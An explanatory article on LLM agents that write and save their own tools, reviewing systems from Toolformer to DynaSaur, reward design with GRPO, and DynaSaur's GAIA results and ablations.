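# Tool creation by LLM agents: fixed toolsets, self-written tools and the effect of incentives

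## Tools, toolsets and ways of giving an agent an incentive

A large language model (LLM) produces text. To search the web, run a calculation or change a file, it has to call a tool, which is a program outside the model. An LLM agent is a model that uses such tools in steps, choosing each action after it receives the result of the last one. Most agents choose from a set of tools that people wrote in advance. Some can also write new functions, save them and reuse them, which researchers call tool creation.

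A tool gap is a task that none of an agent's available tools can do. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave its model five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system, a calendar and a calculator. If a user asked an agent with only these tools to find a time when several colleagues could all meet, it would have no tool for comparing their free hours. The calendar returns only today's date, and the calculator does only the four basic arithmetic operations.

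An agent that cannot add to the set has to work out the overlap in its own text. Weaker models often get this wrong: Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, name meeting scheduling as a task with which GPT-3.5 Turbo struggles. (A stronger model may manage without any tool, so a tool gap does not always mean a failed task.) The other outcome is that the agent writes the missing function. GPT-4 did this in Cai and colleagues' experiments, where its function for the scheduling task intersected time intervals. A simple version in Python takes a few lines:

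```python
def common_slots(calendars):
    """Return the times at which everyone is free."""
    common = calendars[0]
    for other in calendars[1:]:
        common = [(max(a, c), min(b, d))
                  for a, b in common
                  for c, d in other
                  if max(a, c) < min(b, d)]
    return common
```

If one person is free from 9 to 11 and from 14 to 16, and another from 10 to 12 and from 15 to 17, the function returns 10 to 11 and 15 to 16. The same function works for the next meeting if the agent has kept it.

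### Tools, schemas and action spaces

The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model writes the call and its arguments. The program can be anything from a one-line formula to another neural network. The surrounding software executes the structured call and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then continues writing.

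To make a correct request, the model needs a description of the tool. A schema is the machine-readable form of that description, with the tool's name, parameters and types. For the function above it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "common_slots",
  "description": "Return the times at which everyone is free.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "calendars": {
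        "type": "array",
        "description": "One list of [start, end] pairs per person"
      }
    },
    "required": ["calendars"]
  }
}
```

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "function calling" only for tool use in which the arguments must fit a declared schema, so that software can check a request before running it. A created tool needs a good schema as much as good code. If the description above left out the order of start and end, a model given only the schema could call a correct function wrongly.

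Researchers disagree somewhat about which models count as agents. Wang and colleagues use a standard AI textbook's definition, in which an agent perceives and acts on an environment, and conclude that a model with only a calculator arguably does not qualify. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) applies the word more broadly, to tool-calling models that complete goal-oriented tasks. The broader usage is more practical for discussing tool creation, since much of the early work had models write functions for mathematics problems.

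An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can take at a given step. With a fixed toolset, people choose that set in advance and the agent cannot add to it. *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls the original set $A_0$ and the functions the agent system has since written $A'$. The agent then chooses its next action from $A_0 \cup A'$, which grows as $A'$ grows.

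An agent's action space can grow without letting the agent do anything that was impossible before. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that mixes cocktails with basic actions such as moving around and grabbing bottles. A new function could gather the ingredients in the right order and mix them in one call. The model would then not need a long plan, but the agent could already perform every movement inside the function. The scheduling function, by contrast, computes something that no tool in the original set computed.

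Agents that keep the tools they create store them in a tool library. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, a model's prompt can hold the descriptions of five to ten tools but not hundreds, so a library that large needs a separate search step to pick out the few tools that look relevant.

### What counts as creating a tool

People use the phrase "tool creation" loosely for practices that leave very different things behind.

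An agent may write code, run it once and discard it, which is code execution rather than tool creation in the stricter sense. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, SMITH, with systems that include one of this kind, ReTool. ReTool executes code over as many as ten turns and never produces a function with a schema. Such an agent can work around many gaps in its toolset, but it starts from nothing on the next task.

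An agent may also save a function for the current task only. In *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a general function for each problem and then, in a separate step, a call that applies the function to the numbers in the question. Other tasks could use the function, since it has a name and parameters, but a system that writes new functions for every problem accumulates near-duplicates. *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) measured this on TabMWP, a dataset whose 5,376 test questions are word problems about tables. Writing functions separately for each question produced 3,175 functions, while the TroVE system, which shares functions between questions, ended with 10.

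The most demanding practice is to test a function and add it to a library for later tasks. *MetaForge* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) registers a new tool only if its scripts run without errors and a judge model finds that its behaviour matches the request. Cai and colleagues run each new function on three validation examples, but if a test fails at that stage, the model corrects the call in the test and leaves the function unchanged. A function described as "tested" may therefore have done little more than run and give plausible results a few times.

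Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *CRAFT* of a tool library preventing an error. The question gives a stem-and-leaf table, which lists tens in one column and units in the other, and asks for the smallest number of actors in any film. A function written on the spot, as in CREATOR, took the minimum of every row and crashed because one row was empty. Their system retrieved an existing function for such tables and returned the right answer, 22. They chose the example to show off their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

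### Instructions and rewards

The word "incentive" often means an instruction in the prompt. Qian and colleagues tell the model, with worked examples, to write a tool for the problem at hand. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), whose agent *Voyager* plays the game Minecraft, tell GPT-4 to make its function generic because more complex functions will use it later. Such an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it affects the model only while it is in the prompt.

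The functions can still be used after the prompt is gone. In the Voyager experiments, another agent, AutoGPT, failed every attempt at four unfamiliar tasks. With Voyager's library of functions, it completed three of the four at least once in three attempts each. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the benefit came from stored code that any agent could load, not from any learning by GPT-4 itself.

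An outcome reward is a number that depends only on whether the final answer is right, and trainers use it to adjust the model's weights. Creating a tool increases this reward only if the tool leads to a right answer. A creation reward depends on whether the model creates a tool, or creates one and reuses it. In MetaForge, Wei and colleagues use both. A rollout, one complete attempt at a task, receives 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.5 if the agent created a tool that passed the checks and another 0.5 if it called a created tool without error. A rollout with a wrong answer receives neither bonus, so that the model cannot collect them with trivial tools.

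Of these incentives, only the outcome reward and the creation reward can teach the model anything lasting, because only they are used to update its weights. The papers' terminology can obscure this. For example, Zhao and colleagues' system, LearnAct, has a "training stage" in which it scores the agent's success, but the model stays frozen throughout. The stage improves the functions' code and the notes on how to use them.

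### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning is the general name for training on rewards. The model attempts the same task several times, and a scoring rule gives each rollout a reward. Training then makes the text of the better rollouts more probable and the text of the worse ones less so. Many systems decide which rollouts are better with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each one with the others for the same task. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

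$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than its group. *OR Else* (2026), which credits GRPO to the DeepSeekMath paper, notes that the method saves the cost of training a critic, a second model that estimates how well an attempt is going.

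The table compares two rewards on four example rollouts of the scheduling task. The first is an outcome reward alone, and the second adds 0.5 for a correct rollout that creates a tool. In rollout A, the agent writes the tool `common_slots` and finds the right time. In B, it finds the right time without writing a tool. C and D give wrong answers.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Advantage | With creation reward | Advantage |
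|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: creates a tool, correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
| B: creates nothing, correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C: wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
| D: wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |

With the outcome reward the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so A and B come out equal and training strengthens both ways of working. With the creation reward the mean rises to 0.625 and the standard deviation to about 0.65. A pulls ahead, and B's advantage falls by over 40 percent even though B did exactly what it did before. Advantages are relative, so a bonus for one behaviour weakens the push towards its alternatives. (These figures divide by the number of rollouts when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less, which would turn +1.00 into +0.87.)

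Two properties of the formula matter for tool creation. First, if every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that group except through any other terms in the training objective. Second, the advantage applies to the whole rollout. If an agent writes a useless function, ignores it and still answers correctly, training reinforces the useless function along with the rest. Standard GRPO also clips its updates to limit how much the model changes at once. Wei and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model.

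### Image tools and the GAIA benchmark

Many tasks in this field involve images. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the text in an image. Visual question answering (VQA) means asking a model a question about an image, and an agent can call such a model as a tool. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a VQA tool may answer only some questions correctly, which makes it less dependable than a calculator.

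Self-written tools reached an early limit in vision tasks. TroVE first gave the model only ordinary image-processing libraries to answer a dataset of questions about photographs, and the model answered about 1% of them correctly. TroVE then supplied ready-made vision models, including one for visual question answering (VQA). Models of that period could write a function that cropped a picture and passed the crop to a VQA tool, but they could not write a substitute for the VQA tool.

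GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. The questions require reasoning, web browsing and work with files such as spreadsheets, images and audio. *AIOS* (2024) describes its three levels: the first takes at most five steps and few tools, the second takes five to ten steps and several tools, and the third takes long sequences of steps and varied combinations of tools. Each question has a single short correct answer, and the benchmark does not prescribe how an agent should reach it. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) chose GAIA for those reasons in *DynaSaur* to test an agent that writes its own functions. The best of 23 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on the 165 public validation questions.

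### History: from Toolformer to LearnAct

Toolformer, published in February 2023, taught a model when to call tools from a fixed set of five. Schick and colleagues had a model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then updated the model's weights by training it on the text with the remaining calls.

Three papers from May 2023 had models make their own tools. In LATM, Cai and colleagues' system, an expensive model writes a function once, and a cheap one calls it for every later case of the same kind. CREATOR separates writing a general function from applying it, and uses error messages to repair the code. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ChatGPT scored 59.7% with this method, against 53.9% with one-off programs that had the same chance of repair. Voyager added a growing library in which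 later functions can call earlier ones.

CRAFT, a 2024 conference paper, moved tool creation to before the agent sees its test questions. It turns solved training problems into general functions, checks them, removes duplicates and stores the rest. Building the paper's toolsets cost roughly $2,500. TroVE, from January 2024, samples solutions to each question that import a stored function, create a new one or use neither, and keeps the most common answer. It added upkeep by periodically deleting functions that few solutions have used. LearnAct added a revision step, in which the model responds to a failed action on a training task by rewriting the function or adding a note about its proper use.

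At least one of these gains has since shrunk, because most of the apparent benefit of making tools came from making more attempts at each problem. Wang and colleagues reported 20% accuracy for TroVE on MATH, against 12% for the same model without a toolbox. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave both methods 15 attempts per problem. The model without a toolbox rose to 24%, and TroVE reached 25% only after they fixed a fault in how its code chose among answers.

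All of these systems, from LATM to LearnAct, prompted a model without changing its weights. DynaSaur (November 2024) did the same, but let the agent define a new function at any step of a task.

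## How DynaSaur lets an agent write new functions, and what it gains

Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Adobe Research built DynaSaur, a framework around a language model, in 2024. At every step the model writes Python code, which can define a new function. DynaSaur saves the function so the agent can look it up in later tasks. The researchers objected to fixed toolsets because they limit the agent, because people have to foresee and program every action, and because on long tasks the agent has to combine the same basic actions from scratch each time.

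### From a closed set of actions to an open one

The formal description starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps and sees only part of its surroundings. It has six components:

$$(U, A, S, O, T, Z)$$

$U$ is the set of tasks, $A$ the set of actions, $S$ the possible states of the environment and $O$ the possible observations. $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $Z$ the probability of each observation. With a fixed toolset, $A$ is a finite list, $\{a_1, \dots, a_n\}$.

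Nguyen and colleagues replace $A$ with $A^*$, the potentially infinite set of all actions the agent could propose. The transition function changes from $T: S \times A \to P(S)$ to $T: S \times A^* \to P(S)$, where $P(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states, and $Z$ changes in the same way. They define $A_t = \{a_1, \dots, a_t\}$ as the set of actions proposed up to step $t$. A proposed action may be entirely new or may combine earlier ones.

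The agent may propose any action in $A^*$ from its first step, so saving a function to $A_t$ never makes a new action formally possible. It spares the agent from writing the function again, perhaps with a mistake. Any benefit from a growing library must therefore come from convenience and reliability.

Each action in $A^*$ is a Python function. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a format that was general enough for many kinds of task and let actions be built from other actions. Plain text and JSON, which most earlier agents used for tool calls, are weak in both respects. Python also has many free packages, and models of the time already wrote it well.

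### One step of the loop

DynaSaur divides the agent's functions into a human-made set, $A^u$, and a generated set, $A^g$. The human-made set has 13 functions, 11 of which come from AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework. These 11 search the web, navigate web pages, download files, convert files to text and answer questions about images. The other two submit the final answer and search the generated set.

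The prompt always describes the human-made functions, but not the generated ones, because a growing library could overflow the model's context. Given a task $u$, the model produces a thought $h_t$ and a code snippet $a_t$:

$$(h_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid A^u, u, c_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model and $c_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier thoughts, actions and observations in this task. A Python session runs the snippet and returns an observation $o_t$, either the output or an error message. DynaSaur adds the thought, the snippet and the observation to the record before the next step. The agent has at most 20 steps.

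If the snippet defined any new functions, DynaSaur saves them:

$$A^g_t = A^g_{t-1} \cup f(a_t)$$

where $f(a_t)$ is the set of functions defined in the snippet. A snippet that only runs a calculation defines none, so it leaves nothing behind. DynaSaur thus combines one-off code execution with tool creation, and the agent can do either at any step. The saving rule includes no test of whether the function works or whether the task ended in a right answer. MetaForge's checks are much stricter.

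To find a saved function, the agent writes a search query. Each generated function has a docstring, a one-line description of its purpose, and an embedding model turns the docstring into a list of numbers (a vector). The same model does this for the query. DynaSaur then compares the query vector $q$ with each docstring vector $d$ by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

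The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The agent receives the ten functions with the highest values. Because the search uses a function's description and ignores its code, a good function with a poor docstring is hard to find. The search is itself one of the 13 human-made functions, so the agent gets functions from the library only if it calls the search.

### A task worked through the loop

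Suppose a user gives the agent two recordings, `interview_1.wav` and `interview_2.wav`, and asks how many seconds longer the first one is. None of the human-made functions measures the length of a recording. The file reader returns a transcript, which doesn't show how long the recording lasts.

DynaSaur prompts the agent to search the library before writing anything new, so the agent first searches for "length of an audio file". If the library so far holds only functions for spreadsheets and web pages, the search still returns the ten nearest functions. It has no minimum similarity, so the agent has to recognise that none of them fits.

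In the second step the agent's thought is that it can calculate the length from the number of audio samples and the sampling rate. It writes this code:

```python
import wave

def get_wav_duration(path: str) -> float:
    """Return the length of a WAV recording in seconds."""
    with wave.open(path, "rb") as recording:
        return recording.getnframes() / recording.getframerate()

print(get_wav_duration("interview_1.wav"))
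print(get_wav_duration("interview_2.wav"))
```

The Python session prints 754.0 and 692.5, which become the observation. DynaSaur adds `get_wav_duration` to the generated set but doesn't keep the two `print` lines. In the third step, the agent submits 61.5 as its answer.

Some tasks later, another user asks which of five voice memos is the longest. The agent searches again, and this time the docstring of `get_wav_duration` is a close match, so the agent can call the function on each memo without having to write it again. If the memos were MP3 files, the function would fail, because Python's `wave` module reads only WAV. The agent would receive the error message and could write a second function for MP3.

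Whether a function can be reused depends on how the agent first wrote it. A function called `compare_interviews`, with both file names fixed inside it, would have answered the original question just as well but wouldn't have worked on other files. To discourage this, the prompt instructs the agent to use parameters instead of fixed values and to choose generic names, such as `count_objects` instead of `count_apples`.

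### Results on the GAIA test set

For their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues filled the library by running the agent on GAIA's validation questions. They then froze the library and ran the agent on the test questions, whose answers GAIA's maintainers keep private. The agent could still write functions for each test question, but it could not reuse them on later ones. Otherwise, each result would have depended on the order of the questions.

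The table gives the results with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in mid-2024. Nguyen and colleagues ran all four systems themselves on the same version of the model. Of the leading systems on GAIA's leaderboard, only Sibyl and the Hugging Face agent had published their code.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 13.98% | 8.81% | 2.04% | 9.30% | 28 of 301 |
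| Sibyl | 38.71% | 24.53% | 10.20% | 26.58% | 80 of 301 |
| Hugging Face agent | 39.78% | 27.04% | 14.58% | 29.00% | 87 of 300 |
| DynaSaur | 51.61% | 36.48% | 18.37% | 38.21% | 115 of 301 |

(The published figures are percentages, from which the task counts follow. The test set has 301 questions, but the Hugging Face agent's percentages fit only 300, so one Level 3 question seems to be missing from its run.)

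DynaSaur solved 28 more tasks than the Hugging Face agent. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, DynaSaur scored 26.91% and the Hugging Face agent 22.67%, a gap of 13 tasks. Nguyen and colleagues write that DynaSaur beat earlier systems at every level of difficulty, but with the smaller model both agents solved four Level 3 tasks.

The Hugging Face agent also writes Python, but it differs from DynaSaur in several ways, so those 28 tasks don't measure the value of tool creation alone. According to Hugging Face's *Our Transformers Code Agent beats the GAIA benchmark!* (2024), its main agent expresses every action as code and can call functions that it defined earlier in the task. It has no library that lasts from one task to the next. It runs code piece by piece in a restricted interpreter, which stops at anything the user has not explicitly authorised, including Python's ordinary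 command for opening a file. The agent also hands web searches to a second agent and makes a new plan every two steps. DynaSaur's freedom to run any code may matter as much as its saved functions.

The baseline also scored lower in this experiment than its developers at Hugging Face had reported. Nguyen and colleagues had a good reason to rerun the baselines, since they could not tell which version of GPT-4o the originals had used. But DynaSaur's lead shrinks from 28 tasks to 15 if it is compared with the 33.3% that Hugging Face reported on the test set, and to 8 if it is compared with the best score reported by any earlier system, 35.55% from an agent called Trase.

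Hugging Face's developers restricted the interpreter because they worried that a model might, for example, write code that erases the user's files. DynaSaur's agent can access the internet, use the operating system and install packages. Nguyen and colleagues saw no harmful code from GPT-4o but advise running the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer.

### What each part contributes

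An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system and measure the effect, isolates the benefit of writing functions better than a comparison with another agent does. Nguyen and colleagues tested five variants of DynaSaur with GPT-4o on the validation set. To keep the function library independent of the validation questions, they filled it by running the agent on 200 test questions. They didn't need the answers to these, because the rule for saving functions doesn't use them.

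The 165 validation tasks divide into 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3, as *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) also reports. In numbers of tasks solved, the results are:

| Human-made tools | May write functions | Has functions from earlier tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 23 | 32 | 3 | 58 | 35.15% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 25 | 35 | 4 | 64 | 38.79% |
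| Yes | Yes | Yes | 26 | 36 | 7 | 69 | 41.82% |
| No | Yes | No | 18 | 16 | 2 | 36 | 21.82% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 19 | 17 | 2 | 38 | 23.03% |

The agent solved 58 tasks with human-made tools alone, 64 when it could also write functions, and 69 when it also had the library. Removing the human-made tools reduced the total from 64 to 36 without the library and from 69 to 38 with it. Human-made tools therefore contributed far more than created ones. Nguyen and colleagues report relative gains of 10.36% from writing functions, 7.81% from the library and 81.59% from human-made tools. The 10.36% gain is a rise of 3.6 percentage points.

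Writing functions seems to help more when the agent has no human-made tools. With function-writing alone, the agent solved 36 tasks. The ablation has no variant with neither human-made tools nor function-writing, but GPT-4o alone scored 9.30% on the test set, which would be about 15 tasks out of 165. If that rough comparison is fair, function-writing more than doubled the number of tasks the model could solve. The human-made tools could probably have handled most of the 36 tasks too, since an agent that writes its own web requests is rebuilding part of a browser. That would explain why function-writing added so little once the agent had those tools.

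Some human-made tools are also hard to rebuild, such as the model that answers questions about images, which TroVE had to supply ready-made too. Removing the human-made tools reduced the number of tasks solved most on Level 2, from 35 to 16.

The 6-task gain over the fixed toolset is also ambiguous, because it could come entirely from one-off code execution. The variant that may write functions can also run any other Python, and it forgets its functions when the task ends. Only the last gain, of 5 tasks, measures tool creation in the stricter sense, where the agent keeps a library of functions across tasks.

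Those 5 tasks are weak evidence. Nguyen and colleagues write that the agent seldom reuses its old functions. It tends to make them too specific, despite the prompt, and GAIA's questions differ so much that a function written for one rarely suits another. A library that the agent rarely uses seems unlikely to account for a steady improvement, though a few well-chosen functions might.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether a larger library helps, by deleting 25%, 50% and 75% of the generated functions and rerunning the validation tasks. Scores generally rose with the number of functions, most clearly at Level 3. But Level 3 has only 26 tasks, and having a library added just 3 to the number solved. Level 1 scores were highest with a quarter of the functions deleted. They attributed that to chance variation in GPT-4o's output, which they didn't have the budget to measure.

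Each figure in the ablation comes from a single run, and agents' results on GAIA vary from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) separates the variation in GAIA results into differences between questions and differences between an agent's attempts at the same question. Differences between questions accounted for 30.4% to 77.4% of the variation, depending on the model. At the low end, about 70% of the variation came from the agent's own inconsistency. A difference of 5 or 6 tasks between two single runs could easily shrink or disappear in a repeat, while a difference of 28 is much more reliable.

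The validation answers are also public, and *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) warns that an agent with web search could in principle find them. All five variants could reach the web, either with the human-made browser or with Python code, so the public answers are unlikely to explain the ranking, but they make the absolute scores less trustworthy.

Unlike TroVE's gain on MATH, these differences don't come from extra attempts, because every variant worked under the same limit of 20 steps.

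### The tasks that the fixed toolset failed

To learn why writing functions helped, Nguyen and colleagues also examined the tasks that the full agent solved but the agent with only human-made tools failed. For each task, they gave OpenAI's o1-preview model both agents' attempts, the correct answer and a human's solution, and used it to generate a report. They then sorted the failures by hand.

In 12 cases the agent with the fixed toolset lacked a tool the task needed, and in 1 case a human-made tool failed to return the relevant information. The full agent got past all 13 problems by writing its own code. Nguyen and colleagues give the total as 22 tasks, but their percentages fit a total of 21. These 13 cases make up 61.9%, 2 cases of not following instructions make up 9.52%, and 6 cases of other kinds, such as getting stuck, make up 28.57%.

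In one task, a spreadsheet served as a map. The agent had to move from a start cell to an end cell, two cells per turn, without stepping on blue cells, and then give the colour of the cell where it landed on the eleventh turn. The human-made file reader converts a spreadsheet to text and drops the colours, so it returned a table of mostly empty cells. The agent with the fixed toolset kept calling this reader until it ran out of steps. The full agent also tried the reader first, but then wrote a function with `openpyxl`, a Python package for Excel files, that returned the value and colour of every cell, and another function to move across the map.

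This is a tool gap because the information was in the file but no available tool could extract it. It also shows a drawback of restricted interpreters, since Hugging Face's would not have loaded `openpyxl` unless the user had added it to the allowed list beforehand.

In another example, the need for a new function is less clear. The task gave a table that defines an operation on five elements, *a* to *e*, and asked which elements show that the order of the two inputs matters. The agent with the fixed toolset tried to work this out in text and answered *b*, *c*, *e*. The full agent wrote a function that compared every pair in both orders and found the right answer, *b* and *e*. None of the human-made tools could do this, but the table has only 25 entries, and a more careful model could check it without any tool. As models improve, missing tools of this kind will stop causing failures, but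 better reasoning can't recover a colour that the file reader has discarded.

The analysis is one-sided because it includes only tasks that the full agent solved and the other agent failed. In total, the full agent solved 69 tasks and the other agent solved 58, a difference of 11. If the full agent solved 22 tasks that the other failed, it must also have failed 11 that the other solved (or 10, if the true figure is 21 rather than 22). Nguyen and colleagues didn't analyse those failures. Some may be bad luck, but in others the agent may have written a faulty function when a human-made tool would have worked.

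The same numbers allow a rough test of the whole effect of writing and saving functions. On 33 tasks, one agent succeeded where the other failed, and the full agent succeeded on 22 of these. If each agent were equally likely to win each of these tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (7% for a split of 21 to 10). This suggests that writing and saving functions helps, but settling the question would take several more runs.

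The researchers also gave o1-preview somewhat leading instructions. They told it that one agent could write functions and asked it to focus on how that ability affected the result, for better or worse. The count of 13 missing or failing tools is plausible, particularly since the researchers read the reports themselves, but the judgement wasn't blind.

### Measuring how far a library covers new tasks

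Accuracy doesn't tell researchers whether an agent is using its library or writing everything afresh. Nguyen and colleagues propose a measure for this, which they call action coverage. For an action set $A$ and a task $u$ with correct answer $y$, let $\tau$ be one attempt, $|\tau|$ its number of steps and $o_T$ its final output. Coverage is

$$C(A, u) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[1 - \frac{1}{|\tau|}\,\mathbf{1}[o_T = y] \cdot \left|\{(h_i, a_i, o_i) \in \tau : a_i \notin A\}\right|\right]$$

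The last factor counts the steps in which the agent had to write an action that wasn't in the set. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[o_T = y]$ equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over attempts. If an agent solves a task in 8 steps and writes a new action in 2 of them, the coverage for that attempt is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$.

In the first version of the paper, the formula gives a failed task a perfect coverage of 1, because the second term vanishes when the answer is wrong. The published results can't have been calculated that way, because an agent with no human-made tools fails most GAIA tasks, yet mean coverage was 0.07 when the set contained only the function for submitting an answer. Presumably the code gave failed tasks a 0, in which case the measure rises whenever accuracy does, even if the agent doesn't reuse more functions.

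In the experiment, coverage jumped when Nguyen and colleagues added the human-made tools. As they then added generated functions, it fluctuated and drifted modestly upwards. They estimated each point from one attempt per task, which accounts for at least some of the fluctuation. The pattern matches the ablation: the agent relied heavily on tools that people had designed for this kind of work, and its own functions covered only a little more. (Reuse rates in later systems vary. In one of them, *AgentOrchestra* (2025), agents reused about 30% of more than 50 created tools.)

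### Later tests, and GAIA since 2024

Nguyen and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025 for COLM, a conference on language models. The final version keeps the ablation and adds results on four more benchmarks: MATH and TabMWP, which the earlier tool-making systems had used; AIME, an American mathematics competition; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also includes results for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. This addresses a limitation acknowledged in the first version, where every result came from an OpenAI model.

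The added benchmarks broaden the evidence but test the main idea less rigorously than GAIA does. In the paper's first version, Nguyen and colleagues described mathematics problems as typically solvable in a single step, without interacting with an outside environment. An agent that can run Python already has most of what such a problem requires, so there is little for new tools to add. Several of these tests have also become too easy for newer models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists versions of MATH, AIME and GPQA as legacy evaluations.

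The GAIA scores are also out of date. DynaSaur was first on the public leaderboard in November 2024 with 38.21%, or 115 of the 301 tasks. By June 2026 the top test score on GAIA's official leaderboard was 93.36%, from CustomGPT.ai Research Lab, whose system combines several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The company's post *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) gives this as 281 tasks. The maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the validation set because it was "no longer informative". Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), which introduced a successor benchmark, described GAIA's easiest levels as too easy and its hardest questions as close to solved.

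The rise is little evidence for or against tool creation. Some of the high scorers write tools, including AgentOrchestra, which scored 89.04% on the test set. But *Autogenesis* (2026) cautions that the systems in such comparisons use different models, tools and budgets, and sometimes different numbers of attempts. A current model would solve many of the tasks that GPT-4o failed, but DynaSaur's ablation is still useful because it holds the model and the tasks constant.

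### An agent that follows instructions

The phase that Nguyen and colleagues call "training" only adds functions to the library and, as in LearnAct, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The agent gets no reward for a correct answer. It writes functions because the prompt instructs it to look through the available functions, search the library if none is relevant, and define a new function if the search finds nothing suitable. The prompt also names Python packages for reading web pages, spreadsheets and PDF files.

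The experiments therefore show that GPT-4o could create working tools mid-task if it was told that it could and when it should. They don't show that an agent would learn to create tools or would do so unasked. Testing that would require a variant with the same Python session and library but no instructions about new functions, which the ablation doesn't include.

GPT-4o often wrote functions that were too specific to reuse, even though the prompt asks for general ones and gives an example. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing and ordering tasks so that the agent keeps getting similar problems and has more chances to build on its earlier functions.

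## What agents do when nothing rewards tool creation

When no reward encourages tool creation, how often agents create tools varies widely between experiments. In DynaSaur, GPT-4o wrote new functions because its prompt instructed it to. Wei and colleagues let ten models with no training in tool creation request new tools, and one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, made 34 requests in 24,005 tasks. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *CUAWright* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and saved scripts in 89 of 105 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than Qwen3-VL-8B, but its tasks were also far longer, and Lu and colleagues counted almost any saved script as a tool.

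### The tools agents choose by default

Measurements only partly support the guess that an agent working with images might use only basic tools, such as OCR and simple VQA, if it has no incentive to explore. DynaSaur's agent relied on a few image libraries, including one for OCR, but other untrained agents spread their choices across many tools.

The DynaSaur result comes from *OWLViz* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 248 questions about photographs. One question asks how many umbrellas in a street scene have three or more colours. Some of the photographs are dark or blurred, and some questions require a web search. People answered 69.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly. Three members of the OWLViz team had also worked on DynaSaur, which the team tested with GPT-4o.

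Nguyen and colleagues noticed that tool-calling agents made little use of outside tools on these questions. The agents wrote their reasoning as comments in the code, which Python ignores, and then submitted an answer. DynaSaur matched the correct answer exactly on 16.23% of the questions, and GPT-4o alone did so on 16.33%. (DynaSaur was ahead by 26.67% to 19.52% when a judge model also accepted answers with the same meaning.)

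The researchers then told DynaSaur to verify its answer with at least one external tool before submitting it. They call this an incentive, but it is an instruction and involves no reward. For 100 questions, they counted the libraries and models that appeared in the agent's code:

| Name in the code | Usual purpose | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `image` | opening and editing pictures | 118 | 218 |
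| `tags` | probably photo metadata | 38 | 49 |
| `pytesseract` | OCR | 34 | 262 |
| `numpy` | calculations on arrays of numbers | 7 | 65 |
| `yolo` | detecting objects | 1 | 120 |
| `cv2` | image processing | 0 | 23 |
| All mentions | | 258 | 931 |
| Different names | | 21 | 55 |

Without the instruction, `image`, `tags` and `pytesseract` made up 190 of the 258 mentions. The count for `image` is not very informative, since a program needs a library like it just to open a picture. OCR was common, but no VQA tool appears on the list, so the counts support the guess only for OCR. However, the counts cover code that the agent wrote and may leave out calls to DynaSaur's ready-made tool for questions about images.

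The instruction made the agent's choices more varied, and mentions of the object detector YOLO rose from 1 to 120. But the largest increase was in OCR, which the agent already favoured and which rose from 13% of all mentions to 28%.

These are mentions of libraries, so they don't show how many functions the agent saved. Accuracy also rose only slightly, from an exact-match score of 9% to 11%. That is a difference of two questions if the scores come from the same 100, and it could easily be chance. The paper doesn't explain why both scores are well below DynaSaur's 16.23% on the whole benchmark.

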